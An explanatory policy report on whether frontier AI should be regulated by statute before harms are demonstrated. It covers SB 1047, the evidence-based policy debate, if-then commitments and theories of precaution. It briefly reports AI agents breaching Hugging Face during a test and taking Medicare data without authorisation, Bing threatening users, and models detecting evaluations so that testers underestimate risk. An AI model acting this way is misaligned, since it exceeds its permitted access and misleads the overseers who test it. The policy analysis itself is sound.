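# Whether frontier AI should be regulated by statute before harms are demonstrated

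## The question and the terms it uses

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Policymakers in Washington, London and Canberra are still debating whether to regulate these companies with laws written specifically for AI; the European Union has already passed such a law. Most of the disagreement is about timing. Some people want the law in place before an AI system has done serious damage, because the damage could be very large or impossible to undo. Others want to wait for the damage, or at least for much firmer evidence that it is coming, because a legislature that acts early has to guess what to forbid, and a wrong guess has downsides too.

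Few people on either side claim to be certain. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of lawmakers that his government's AI Security Institute thinks AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. The institute is not certain of this, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Much of the dispute is over what a legislature should do with such a warning. The possible gains from AI are also large and uncertain. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, uses OECD productivity figures to estimate that AI could add as much as £400 billion to the British economy over a decade. An opponent of early law can argue that regulation puts that sum at risk. The committee draws the opposite lesson, arguing that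 people will not adopt a technology they do not trust.

### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and plan a purchase, whereas older systems each did one job. A statute needs a more precise definition so that companies can tell whether they are covered, and lawmakers have tried several.

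US laws most often define a frontier model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Several set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, so legal duties can apply before anyone knows what the model can do. However, the number of operations is only an indirect measure of capability. As methods improve, a developer can reach the same capability with fewer operations and stay below the threshold.

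A law can also define frontier AI by money. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by Representative Ted Lieu, covers a system whose training cost over $100 million in computing. Under a second test, an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The second test seems to leave out a new model, which has no previous year of sales. Australian government documents use no numbers and define frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). A definition in words keeps up with the technology, but it leaves a company near the boundary unsure whether the law applies to it.

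### Statutes, promises, orders and judgments

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It binds the people it covers whether or not they agree, it usually carries penalties, and it lasts until the legislature changes it. Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act, for example, requires online services, including AI chatbots, to reduce foreseeable harms to their users. It passed the Senate in November 2026 by 36 votes to 23 and the House of Representatives by 97 to 43, according to WPXI's *Australia passes online safety law*. The opposition leader has promised to repeal it if his party wins in 2028, but he would need majorities in both houses to do so.

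A voluntary commitment is a promise, such as the accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September 2026. The accord relies mainly on internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. In December the White House announced target dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and they "will aim" to have a committee of each board review compliance by 31 January 2027, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company would not break the law merely by missing either date.

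An executive order is a president's instruction to the government's own agencies, based on powers that the constitution or an existing statute grants. It can affect companies indirectly. President Biden's order of October 2023, for example, used an existing defence-production law to make developers report on their largest training runs. A later president can quickly revoke an order, as President Trump did with Biden's in January 2025. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Trump issued an order of his own on the day of the accord, and that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

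A court judgment settles a dispute about something that has already happened. The penalty can be large. In October 2026 an American judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion after a jury found that the company had deceived users about privacy on Facebook, according to Action News Jax's *Australia set to pass a digital duty of care law*. But a court has to wait for someone to bring a case, and it can apply only existing law.

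### Rules before harm and liability after it

Ex ante regulation means rules that bind before any harm has happened. Ex post liability means legal responsibility enforced after harm, mainly through the courts. A statute can create either or both. The Australian act requires companies to lower risks in advance, and an amendment by the Greens gives people a right to sue social media companies for harms suffered online. Two proposals in the US Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would create ex post liability by letting victims of hacking by AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) sue the operators and developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A person could support both proposals and still oppose every rule that binds a developer in advance.

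Liability affects behaviour before harm occurs, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. That reason is stronger when victims can prove what caused their loss and the company can pay for it, as is often the case with ordinary accidents. The threat of a lawsuit deters much less when a disaster would cost more than the company is worth, and this is one of the main reasons people give for ex ante rules.

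Ex ante rules can regulate process or substance. Process regulation governs how developers work, including what they must document, test and report, while substantive regulation governs what they may build, release or do with their systems. In November 2026, iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported, Australian ministers proposed requiring frontier companies to manage serious risks, maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation and disclose incidents rapidly. These are mostly process duties. A rule that forbids a company to release a model without approval is substantive and much more intrusive, so evidence that would justify process duties may fall well short of justifying such a rule.

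### Three meanings of "demonstrated harm"

The phrase has a plain sound, but people in this debate use it for quite different things.

"Demonstrated harm" sometimes means injury that has already occurred, such as deaths or financial losses that someone can trace to an AI system. The size of the injury matters as much as whether it occurred. Everyday harms such as AI-assisted scams are real, and a government can act against them without a theory of frontier AI risk. Frontier laws target much larger harms. Several US laws and bills define a catastrophic risk as, roughly, a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from specified causes. Someone who argues that AI has not yet caused demonstrated harm presumably means harm on that scale.

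The phrase can also include near misses, events in which a safeguard failed but serious harm did not follow. The Commons committee counts the lack of any duty to report incidents and near misses among ten critical weaknesses in British safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. A near miss is real-world evidence, but using it requires a further argument about what would have happened if luck or circumstances had been different.

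The third meaning is a dangerous capability that evaluators measure in a test. Before release, they might check whether a model can break into a computer network or give useful help with a biological weapon. No one has been hurt, and perhaps no safeguard has failed. The test shows that the model can do the dangerous thing under test conditions, but it remains unclear how far that result applies outside them.

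A legislator's vote can depend on what counts as demonstrated harm, as one event shows. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software, during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced exploitation. A legislator who is waiting for catastrophic injury finds none here and can reasonably vote to wait. One who counts near misses has a clear case, since the agent got out of a test and into another company's systems. One who accepts measured capability would have been satisfied by a high enough score in the evaluation, even without the breach. On this last view, a statute passed today would not come before harm is demonstrated, so the question in this report's title partly no longer applies.

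Lawmakers face the same choice when they draft the statute. Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. His bill would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A reportable incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate attack on a system to find its weaknesses), and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. The bill would probably not cover the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, because the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast noted.

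### Four positions

Most participants in the debate hold some version of one of these:

- Wait, and rely on existing law until a gap in it becomes plain. Australia's National AI Plan took this line on major AI incidents, which the government meant to handle through its existing crisis arrangements, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*.
- Require disclosure and testing now, and normally leave the decision to build or release a model with its developer. California already makes large developers publish safety frameworks, their written plans for managing severe risks, and Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, in the account of Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.
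- Require permission or impose limits now, so that a public authority can stop a model before its release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime for advanced models, in the description of Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.
- Prohibit the most advanced systems, on the ground that nobody knows how to control them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence, broadly AI that exceeds human intelligence, and to pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

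Real proposals combine these categories. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, consists largely of audits, safety assessments and incident reports, which fall under disclosure and testing. But it would also give the Commerce Secretary a power to impose limits, by suspending a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted by Crowell & Moring. Representative Pramila Jayapal would license companies as well as models. Under her framework, any AI company valued at $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Some campaigners for a halt see it as a way to reach one of the milder positions. Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable wants all frontier development to stop, told the WPXI report's interviewers that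 a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation.

Governments also change their position on the scale. According to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), Andrew Charlton, speaking for Australia's Labor government in July 2026, still described AI safety as work for every relevant regulator, "backed by laws that already exist and are strengthened where they need to be". The government then learned that an OpenAI agent had taken information without authorisation from a Medicare statistics portal in June. It was not clear that the breach had broken any Australian law. By November the government wanted a dedicated regulator and mandatory standards.

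### From 2023 to December 2026

In July 2023 seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing and security. Biden's executive order followed in October, and Britain founded its institute the same year. The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024. Because of that precedent, the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, called Australia's claim to be first with a single national framework overstated. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill to put safety duties on frontier developers, and a year later he signed a lighter law, in effect since January 2026. The agent breaches came to light between July and September 2026, and the White House accord came at the end of September. In November, Democrats won majorities in both houses of the next Congress, of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November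 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). As of 4 December 2026 the United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety. It has the accord, several state laws (New York's takes effect in January 2027) and three bills in Congress that Hashim and colleagues consider serious, one of them still a discussion draft. In the EU, the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Britain has no frontier statute, and its institute depends on companies' cooperation. The Commons committee wants a bill in the next session, while Burnham is seeking an international "Manchester Compact" through the G20, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Australia has announced its standards and regulator but not yet legislated for them, and Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) expects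 the supporting legislation to reach Parliament in early 2027.

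## How much evidence a legislature should require

Much of the writing on this question grew out of the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener. The bill passed both houses in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Opponents said that nobody had demonstrated the harms it targeted. Supporters replied that a law meant to prevent catastrophes has to be passed before the first one happens.

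### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have imposed duties on developers that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. The duties were aimed at preventing "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

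Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down, and write a protocol for testing whether it could cause critical harm. Before release, it had to assess the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. An independent auditor would check compliance every year from 2026. The developer also had to report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The definition had no exemption for tests, so it came closer to covering a breach like the one at Hugging Face than Lieu's 2026 bill does.

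Nearly all of SB 1047's requirements concerned process, but one substantive clause barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers judged that risk themselves and needed no licence, but the attorney general could sue over their judgement and ask a court for an injunction. The heaviest fines, up to 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones, applied only where a violation had caused injury, damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. So although SB 1047 was ex ante regulation, much of the financial pressure it put on developers would have come once harm had occurred or was imminent.

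### The objections and the veto

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which the bill did not address (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also objected that nobody had developed standardised evaluations that developers could use to confirm that a model could cause critical harm. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which industry and policy groups signed, went further and called the harms "entirely theoretical" because no one had yet used such a model to cause a mass-casualty event.

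The lack of past disasters is weak evidence that frontier AI is safe, because the record covers only models that already exist. Lofgren's point about tests is harder to answer. If no one can measure whether a model is dangerous, developers cannot be sure they are obeying the law.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that the government's standards body had already published detailed draft guidance, and that the largest developers had promised similar testing to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. He added that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never legislate. That last claim is too strong, because standards do mature. But the bill mostly required reasonable care, which courts regularly judge in fields where the technical standards are unsettled. The drawback of such a flexible duty is that companies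 learn exactly what it requires only when someone sues. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), who supported the bill, called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*.

Newsom (2024) did not adopt NetChoice's standard, writing in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He found "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" missing. He did not define the phrase, but it most naturally means a measured trend in what AI systems can do, projected forward. On that reading, a legislature could meet the requirement with test results before anyone had been injured.

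His other main complaint was about the threshold. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. This is an argument for a wider law, and it is in tension with his objection that the bill imposed stringent standards on even basic uses of a large model. Senator Scott Wiener noticed this too, complaining in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

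### The case for a high standard

Five days before the veto, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They reasoned that significant legislation without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good.

The seventeen signatories were not defending inaction. They expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future and wanted an early-warning system, with laboratory tests before release and reports of misuse afterwards. They thought that transparency requirements would help people analyse risks, and that a registry of capable models might too. They were sceptical of compute thresholds, for which they saw "no solid evidence". And they proposed four milestones:

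- a taxonomy of the ways AI could cause harm
- research on the marginal risk of AI in each of them
- a taxonomy of possible policy interventions
- a blueprint that matches conditions in society, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses

The key terms are undefined, so a legislator who accepted every sentence would still not know whether SB 1047's annual audits were "highly committal" or what evidence would meet a high standard. The milestones have no dates, and nobody is responsible for announcing when researchers have reached them.

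Casado (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a blunter version of the case in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. He bases his argument on marginal risk, meaning what AI adds to the risks of existing computer systems. Governments have refined the rules for those systems over decades, and he argues that lawmakers should depart from them only once they understand the marginal risk. In his view, the internet met this test because worms were a new kind of threat and because a country that relied more on computers became more vulnerable than its rivals, but AI had not met it by December 2024. He also cites warnings that he considers mistaken. Many people called OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet companies had since run far more powerful models for years with little effect on security threats. Others had predicted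 that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election, but he saw no meaningful example of it.

Marginal risk is worth asking about, because restricting an AI model achieves little if a would-be attacker can already get the same help from a search engine. But SB 1047 already had a version of this test, in its exclusion for information that people could find elsewhere. The failed alarms deserve some weight, mostly as a reason to distrust confident early warnings, but they are much weaker evidence about models that nobody had built when Casado wrote. A more serious difficulty for his position is that developers hold much of the information needed to estimate marginal risk. Waiting is valuable when better information is on its way, but someone has to produce and share it. A law that made developers share it would be one of the departures that Casado wants to postpone.

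### The reply: missing evidence as a reason to act

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) base their reply on this difficulty in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept that policy needs evidence, but argue that legislators who demand too much of it before acting make it harder to get.

The available evidence on AI harms may be skewed. Developers choose what to disclose. After users found in February 2023 that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened them, the company patched the problem but never published a report on the causes. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. Explicit prejudice in a model's answers is easy to spot, while subtle bias often survives the training meant to remove it. A good safety record can also mislead, because some systems work well until they fail disastrously. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before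 it exploded in 1986.

The remaining biases concern who does the research. AI researchers come disproportionately from a few countries and backgrounds, so they may overlook harms such as caste discrimination in India. A study of 100 prominent machine-learning papers found technical performance valued far more often than users' rights or ethical principles. Companies that regulation would affect also do a great deal of the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

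Because of these biases, a lack of evidence is not very reassuring, but it does not follow that catastrophe is likely. Several of the biases hide everyday harms such as discrimination, which Lofgren thought the bill neglected. Developers can also have an incentive to overstate the dangers. Hiscott (2025), who largely agrees with Casper and colleagues, mentions in *Smokescreen* a cynical theory that AI executives do this so that regulators will depend on them for guidance. A legislator who takes the bias argument seriously therefore has reason to want information from outside the companies, whether it suggests more danger or less.

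Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive and process regulation. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. They argue that limited understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not a decisive one. For process rules, limited understanding is a reason to act, because those rules are how a government comes to understand the risk.

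The same reasoning lets them defend compute thresholds, which they admit are a poor proxy for danger. If a badly set threshold decides who must register a model, some companies fill in unnecessary forms. If it decides which models a company may release, the mistake could be much more serious. On this view, different parts of SB 1047 required different amounts of evidence. Weak evidence counted against the ban on dangerous releases but in favour of most of the other provisions, and Newsom had to sign or veto the bill as a whole.

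Fifteen objectives turn the argument into a legislative programme. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and evaluate systems. Developers would register their frontier models and document:

- the model's basic facts and intended behaviour
- internal risk assessments, and assessments by independent third parties
- plans to reduce risk, and monitoring after release
- security measures, computing resources and shutdown procedures

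Authorities would see these documents in full, and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers. The last three objectives are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers, and ensure that substantial incidents are reported promptly. None of the fifteen objectives depends on which risk is most serious, so a legislature could adopt them without first ranking risks such as fraud and bioweapons.

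Most of the list is paperwork. Casper and colleagues think it matters because companies otherwise have a reason not to record dangers, since an opposing lawyer can later show the record to a jury. They quote legal advice that warns businesses about engineers who report design flaws by email. A company that follows such advice ends up with less evidence of risk, however safe or dangerous its products are. Under a duty to document, companies could no longer choose to leave the dangers they find unrecorded.

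They also scored seven jurisdictions (Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States) against the list as of February 2025. The EU received at least partial credit on fourteen of the fifteen items. Britain received credit on one, for its institute. The United States also received credit for an institute, and partial credit for proposed rules on registering models and reporting computing power. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documents. The scores measure written rules, some of which were not then in force, and the American scores predate California's law on safety frameworks.

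### How well the reply holds up

The argument depends most on whether process rules really place little burden on developers. Casper and colleagues think they do, because process rules restrict developers less than bans do and because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding practices, such as risk assessments. Both reasons are plausible, but neither is a measurement of the burden, which differs a lot among the fifteen duties. Registering a model may take little more than a form, while an independent assessment needs expert staff and access to an unreleased model, and could delay a launch. Companies that test voluntarily also decide how thorough to be, which a statute might not allow.

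Compliance costs are probably not the main problem for the developers SB 1047 covered. A company that has spent $100 million on computing for one model would add only 1% to that cost by spending $1 million on compliance. The same $1 million would be much harder on a small company, so the argument that compliance is cheap gets weaker as the threshold for coverage falls.

The documents also have a less obvious drawback. Casper and colleagues expect them to change behaviour because judges and the public can hold them against a careless developer. If that happens, the burden goes beyond the time spent on forms. A developer that expects to see its own risk assessment in court may delay a model or decide against releasing it openly. That could be a very good outcome, but it is a substantive effect of a process rule, and anyone who counts it as a benefit should also count it as a drawback. Casper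 and colleagues' description of the downside as "practically negligible" applies to registration, not to the whole list.

Opponents also worry that process rules lead to stricter ones. Hiscott thinks this unlikely, since lawmakers would still have to pass a separate substantive law. Casper and colleagues give a better answer, conceding that it could happen, but because the resulting information had persuaded policymakers. They add that it would be odd to protect a democracy from information about the products it uses.

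Reporting requirements work if the information is good and legislators read it well. A long list of incident reports may look alarming when nobody knows how often the systems ran without trouble. A regulator created to collect reports may also seek more powers. Reporting requirements could therefore lead to stricter rules, though there is little evidence of this so far. The push for stricter American law in 2026 seems to owe more to the Hugging Face breach than to routine filings.

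Casper and colleagues also criticize the people calling for more evidence. They report that five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 paper had industry positions that the paper did not disclose. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded companies that AI regulation might affect, including Databricks and Together.ai. In October 2024 the group added a note that several signatories had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Casper and colleagues connect this to tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which spent decades using scientific doubt to delay regulation.

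The criticism of the disclosure is fair, because the paper was meant for policymakers and they should have been told about the financial ties. But that criticism does not rebut the paper's argument. Financial ties matter most when readers have to take a writer's word for something, such as the result of an unpublished test. The 2024 paper reports no such result. It proposes a rule about how evidence should relate to policy, which readers can judge for themselves. The ties matter more for Casado's assertion that AI "appears to be tremendously safe", which rests on his own reading of the record, though he published it openly on his firm's website. Several signatories' later actions also fit poorly with a plan to delay.

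### Where the two sides moved together

After the veto, Newsom asked three scholars to help California work out an approach. One was Fei-Fei Li, who had signed the 2024 paper and was among the five whom Casper and colleagues named. The group published its findings in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It took no position on any bill, but it rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. It also counted historical comparison, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. The group wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that one would cause extensive harm.

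The nuclear example illustrates the principle but makes the case for AI look stronger than it is. Physicists can make that prediction because they have a well-tested theory of what happens in a bomb. No comparable theory predicts what a larger AI model will do, and the same report describes current evaluation methods as ad hoc and not yet rigorous. A legislature should consider modelling as evidence, but it still has to judge how reliable that modelling is.

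The group also recorded how much had changed in the nine months since the veto. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that they were needed. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks. These were the companies' own assessments, and the models are now old. Still, they are close to the empirical evidence of AI's trajectory that Newsom had asked for less than a year earlier. The California group recommended policies that would produce more such evidence, including public disclosure by developers, legal protection for outside researchers and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It kept its analysis focused on marginal risk.

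In July 2025 all seventeen signatories of the 2024 paper published again, with three leaders and writers of the California group. They now urged governments to give incentives for testing before release and to require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. They acknowledged that people had sometimes used "evidence-based policy" to justify inaction. This time many also listed their company roles.

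By then, both camps wanted governments to make developers produce information before anyone had proved a catastrophic risk, and both thought that stricter rules should require more evidence. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about substantive rules, such as SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

### The evidence dilemma and if-then commitments

For those rules, more reporting does not solve the problem of when to act. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a review by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Early measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", as Bommasani and colleagues quote it in the California report. But if AI capabilities leap suddenly, waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk.

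Deciding how much evidence to require is harder when AI capabilities may jump from one model to the next. A legislature can watch warning signs build up and act in time if capabilities improve gradually, but with a sudden jump, good evidence and serious danger may arrive together. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, supposed that legislation might take 24 months, and a developer can release several models in that time.

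With if-then commitments, lawmakers or companies try to do the slow work of agreeing on rules early. They decide now that if a model shows a specified capability, its developer must have specified safeguards in place. Transformer cites an example from Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea. Suppose a model could stand in for an expert adviser on producing chemical or biological weapons. Its developer could deploy it only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. The developer would also have to store the model securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Until a model shows the capability, the developer only has to make a plan and keep testing.

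Such a rule is attractive because people who disagree about the future can agree on it. Someone who expects no dangerous capability should expect the rule to impose little burden, and someone who expects one soon gets the safeguard. Transformer pointed out that the rule is also very close to the fourth milestone in the 2024 paper, the blueprint matching conditions to responses. It is fair to ask a sceptic who wants evidence first which evidence would be enough.

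However, an if-then rule's safeguard never takes effect if evaluators miss the capability that should trigger it. Bommasani and colleagues reported in 2025 that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, which could lead testers to underestimate the danger. If-then rules are also better suited to risks that evaluators can look for before release, such as help with a weapon. They are harder to apply to harm that builds up slowly across millions of users, because there may be no single capability to serve as a trigger.

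Companies can make the commitments voluntarily, but competition gives them a reason to drop the inconvenient ones. Governments can write the triggers into law, but if they pick the wrong capability or a poor test, they have to amend the statute to fix it. Transformer favours a middle option, a law that requires companies to write commitments and keep them but lets them choose the content, and it interprets SB 1047 as a bill of this kind. Under such a law, a company could set its own trigger too high to matter. SB 1047 partly addressed this by allowing a court, when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, to consider whether the developer's protocol was worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models. This comparison is close to the one objective on which Casper and colleagues gave no jurisdiction any credit.

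## Theories of acting under uncertainty

Legislators faced poorly understood dangers long before frontier AI existed. Environmental lawyers developed one set of theories for pollution and pesticides, and economists developed another for dams and other projects that are hard to reverse. People on both sides of the AI debate borrow from these theories, often without saying which version they mean.

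### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle has a weak form and a strong form. Governments adopted the weak form in June 1992 as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. They agreed that when the environment faces "serious or irreversible damage", governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect it.

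Principle 15 covers only serious or irreversible threats, and a government can still refuse a measure that costs too much for what it achieves. If extended from the environment to AI, the principle would be a reply to NetChoice's complaint that SB 1047's harms were "entirely theoretical". It would not show that Newsom was wrong to veto the bill, since he also thought the bill targeted the wrong models, and a badly targeted measure may not be cost-effective.

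The best-known strong form of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. As SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) records, they called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. They placed the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity. The statement does not require the threat to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective. It does require decision-makers to examine all the alternatives, including no action, so the group evidently expected some weighing of options.

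The strong form of the precautionary principle would require frontier AI developers to prove that a model is safe before building or releasing it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) compares this to how the US Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines.

### Sunstein's objection and the replies

The strong form of the precautionary principle blocks any activity that threatens harm until someone proves it safe. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that it "leads in no direction at all", because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. A licensing law might prevent a cyberattack, but it might also delay a medical discovery that would have saved lives, so the principle would block the law as well.

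He attributes the principle's popularity to how people think about risk. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, trust nature more than new technology, and worry about dangers that come easily to mind. They also focus on how bad an outcome would be, neglect its probability, and overlook the side effects of regulation. Some of this applies to AI. A breach like the one at Hugging Face makes the news, while nobody reports on the drug a delayed model would have helped find. But the same habits can make people complacent. Nobody has a vivid memory of an AI catastrophe, so the danger may come to mind less easily than it should.

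Sunstein does not ask regulators to wait for certainty, and he accepts that even a low risk of disaster can justify large expense, as it does with terrorism. In the abstract of *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), he proposes balancing costs against benefits instead of following the precautionary principle. That is sensible when both can be estimated reasonably well, but for frontier AI the probabilities are among the main things in dispute.

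Noah Sachs, another American legal scholar, defends the strong form in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*. He argues that it makes companies research the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt, without requiring them to eliminate all risk or ignoring trade-offs. This reading avoids the paralysis because the burden of proof falls on the company, and the government does not have to prove its own rule harmless. However, a burden of proof only works if there is an accepted way to meet it, such as a clinical trial for a drug. Lofgren's complaint about SB 1047 was that AI developers had no such standardised test, and without one, a duty to prove safety could amount to a ban.

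A second reply is to reserve strong precaution for catastrophic or irreversible harm. Sunstein's objection is strongest when both options carry risks of a similar size. If only one of them could end in catastrophe, the principle supports choosing the other.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors gave a mathematical version of this reply in a 2014 paper about genetically modified crops. The paper deals with ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis lets later gains make up for earlier losses, but after ruin there are no later gains. Small chances of ruin also add up, so that a 1% chance every year comes to about 63% over a century. Taleb and his co-authors therefore wanted to place the burden of proof on anyone whose activity might cause ruin. They limited this to harm that can spread through a whole system and left local accidents, even severe ones,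 to ordinary risk analysis.

Several US AI laws define catastrophic risk as starting at roughly 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which would be terrible but far short of ruin. The ruin argument applies only to the most extreme outcomes, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control over AI. It also assumes that the yearly chance of ruin stays constant. If that chance started at 1% and safety research halved it every year, the cumulative chance would never exceed about 2%.

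Winter and Bullock accept that the catastrophic-harm argument is sound in theory but doubt that it is much help in deciding AI policy. If democracies restricted their own developers, authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research. Powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Restricting AI and not restricting it would then both carry a chance of ruin, and Sunstein's objection would apply again. This is a fair reply to someone who treats the mere possibility of extinction as decisive. But it does not show that the two chances are equal, and a legislature would still have to compare them.

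### When a choice is hard to undo

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, that arises even when everyone agrees on how much risk to accept. While a technology is new, a government can change its course easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The Collingridge dilemma differs from the evidence dilemma in the *International AI Safety Report* because even good evidence may be of little use if it comes late. For example, schools may find it impossible to give up language models even if it becomes clear that the models harm students' learning. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

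In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why keeping a choice open is valuable by studying projects that permanently change a natural place. Suppose officials can dam a valley now, or wait a year and learn how much the valley is worth. If they wait, they can still build the dam, but once they build it, they can't act on what they learn. So the expected benefits of building now have to exceed the expected costs by enough to make up for the lost choice. Economists call the value of that choice option value, and it exists even for someone who doesn't dislike risk.

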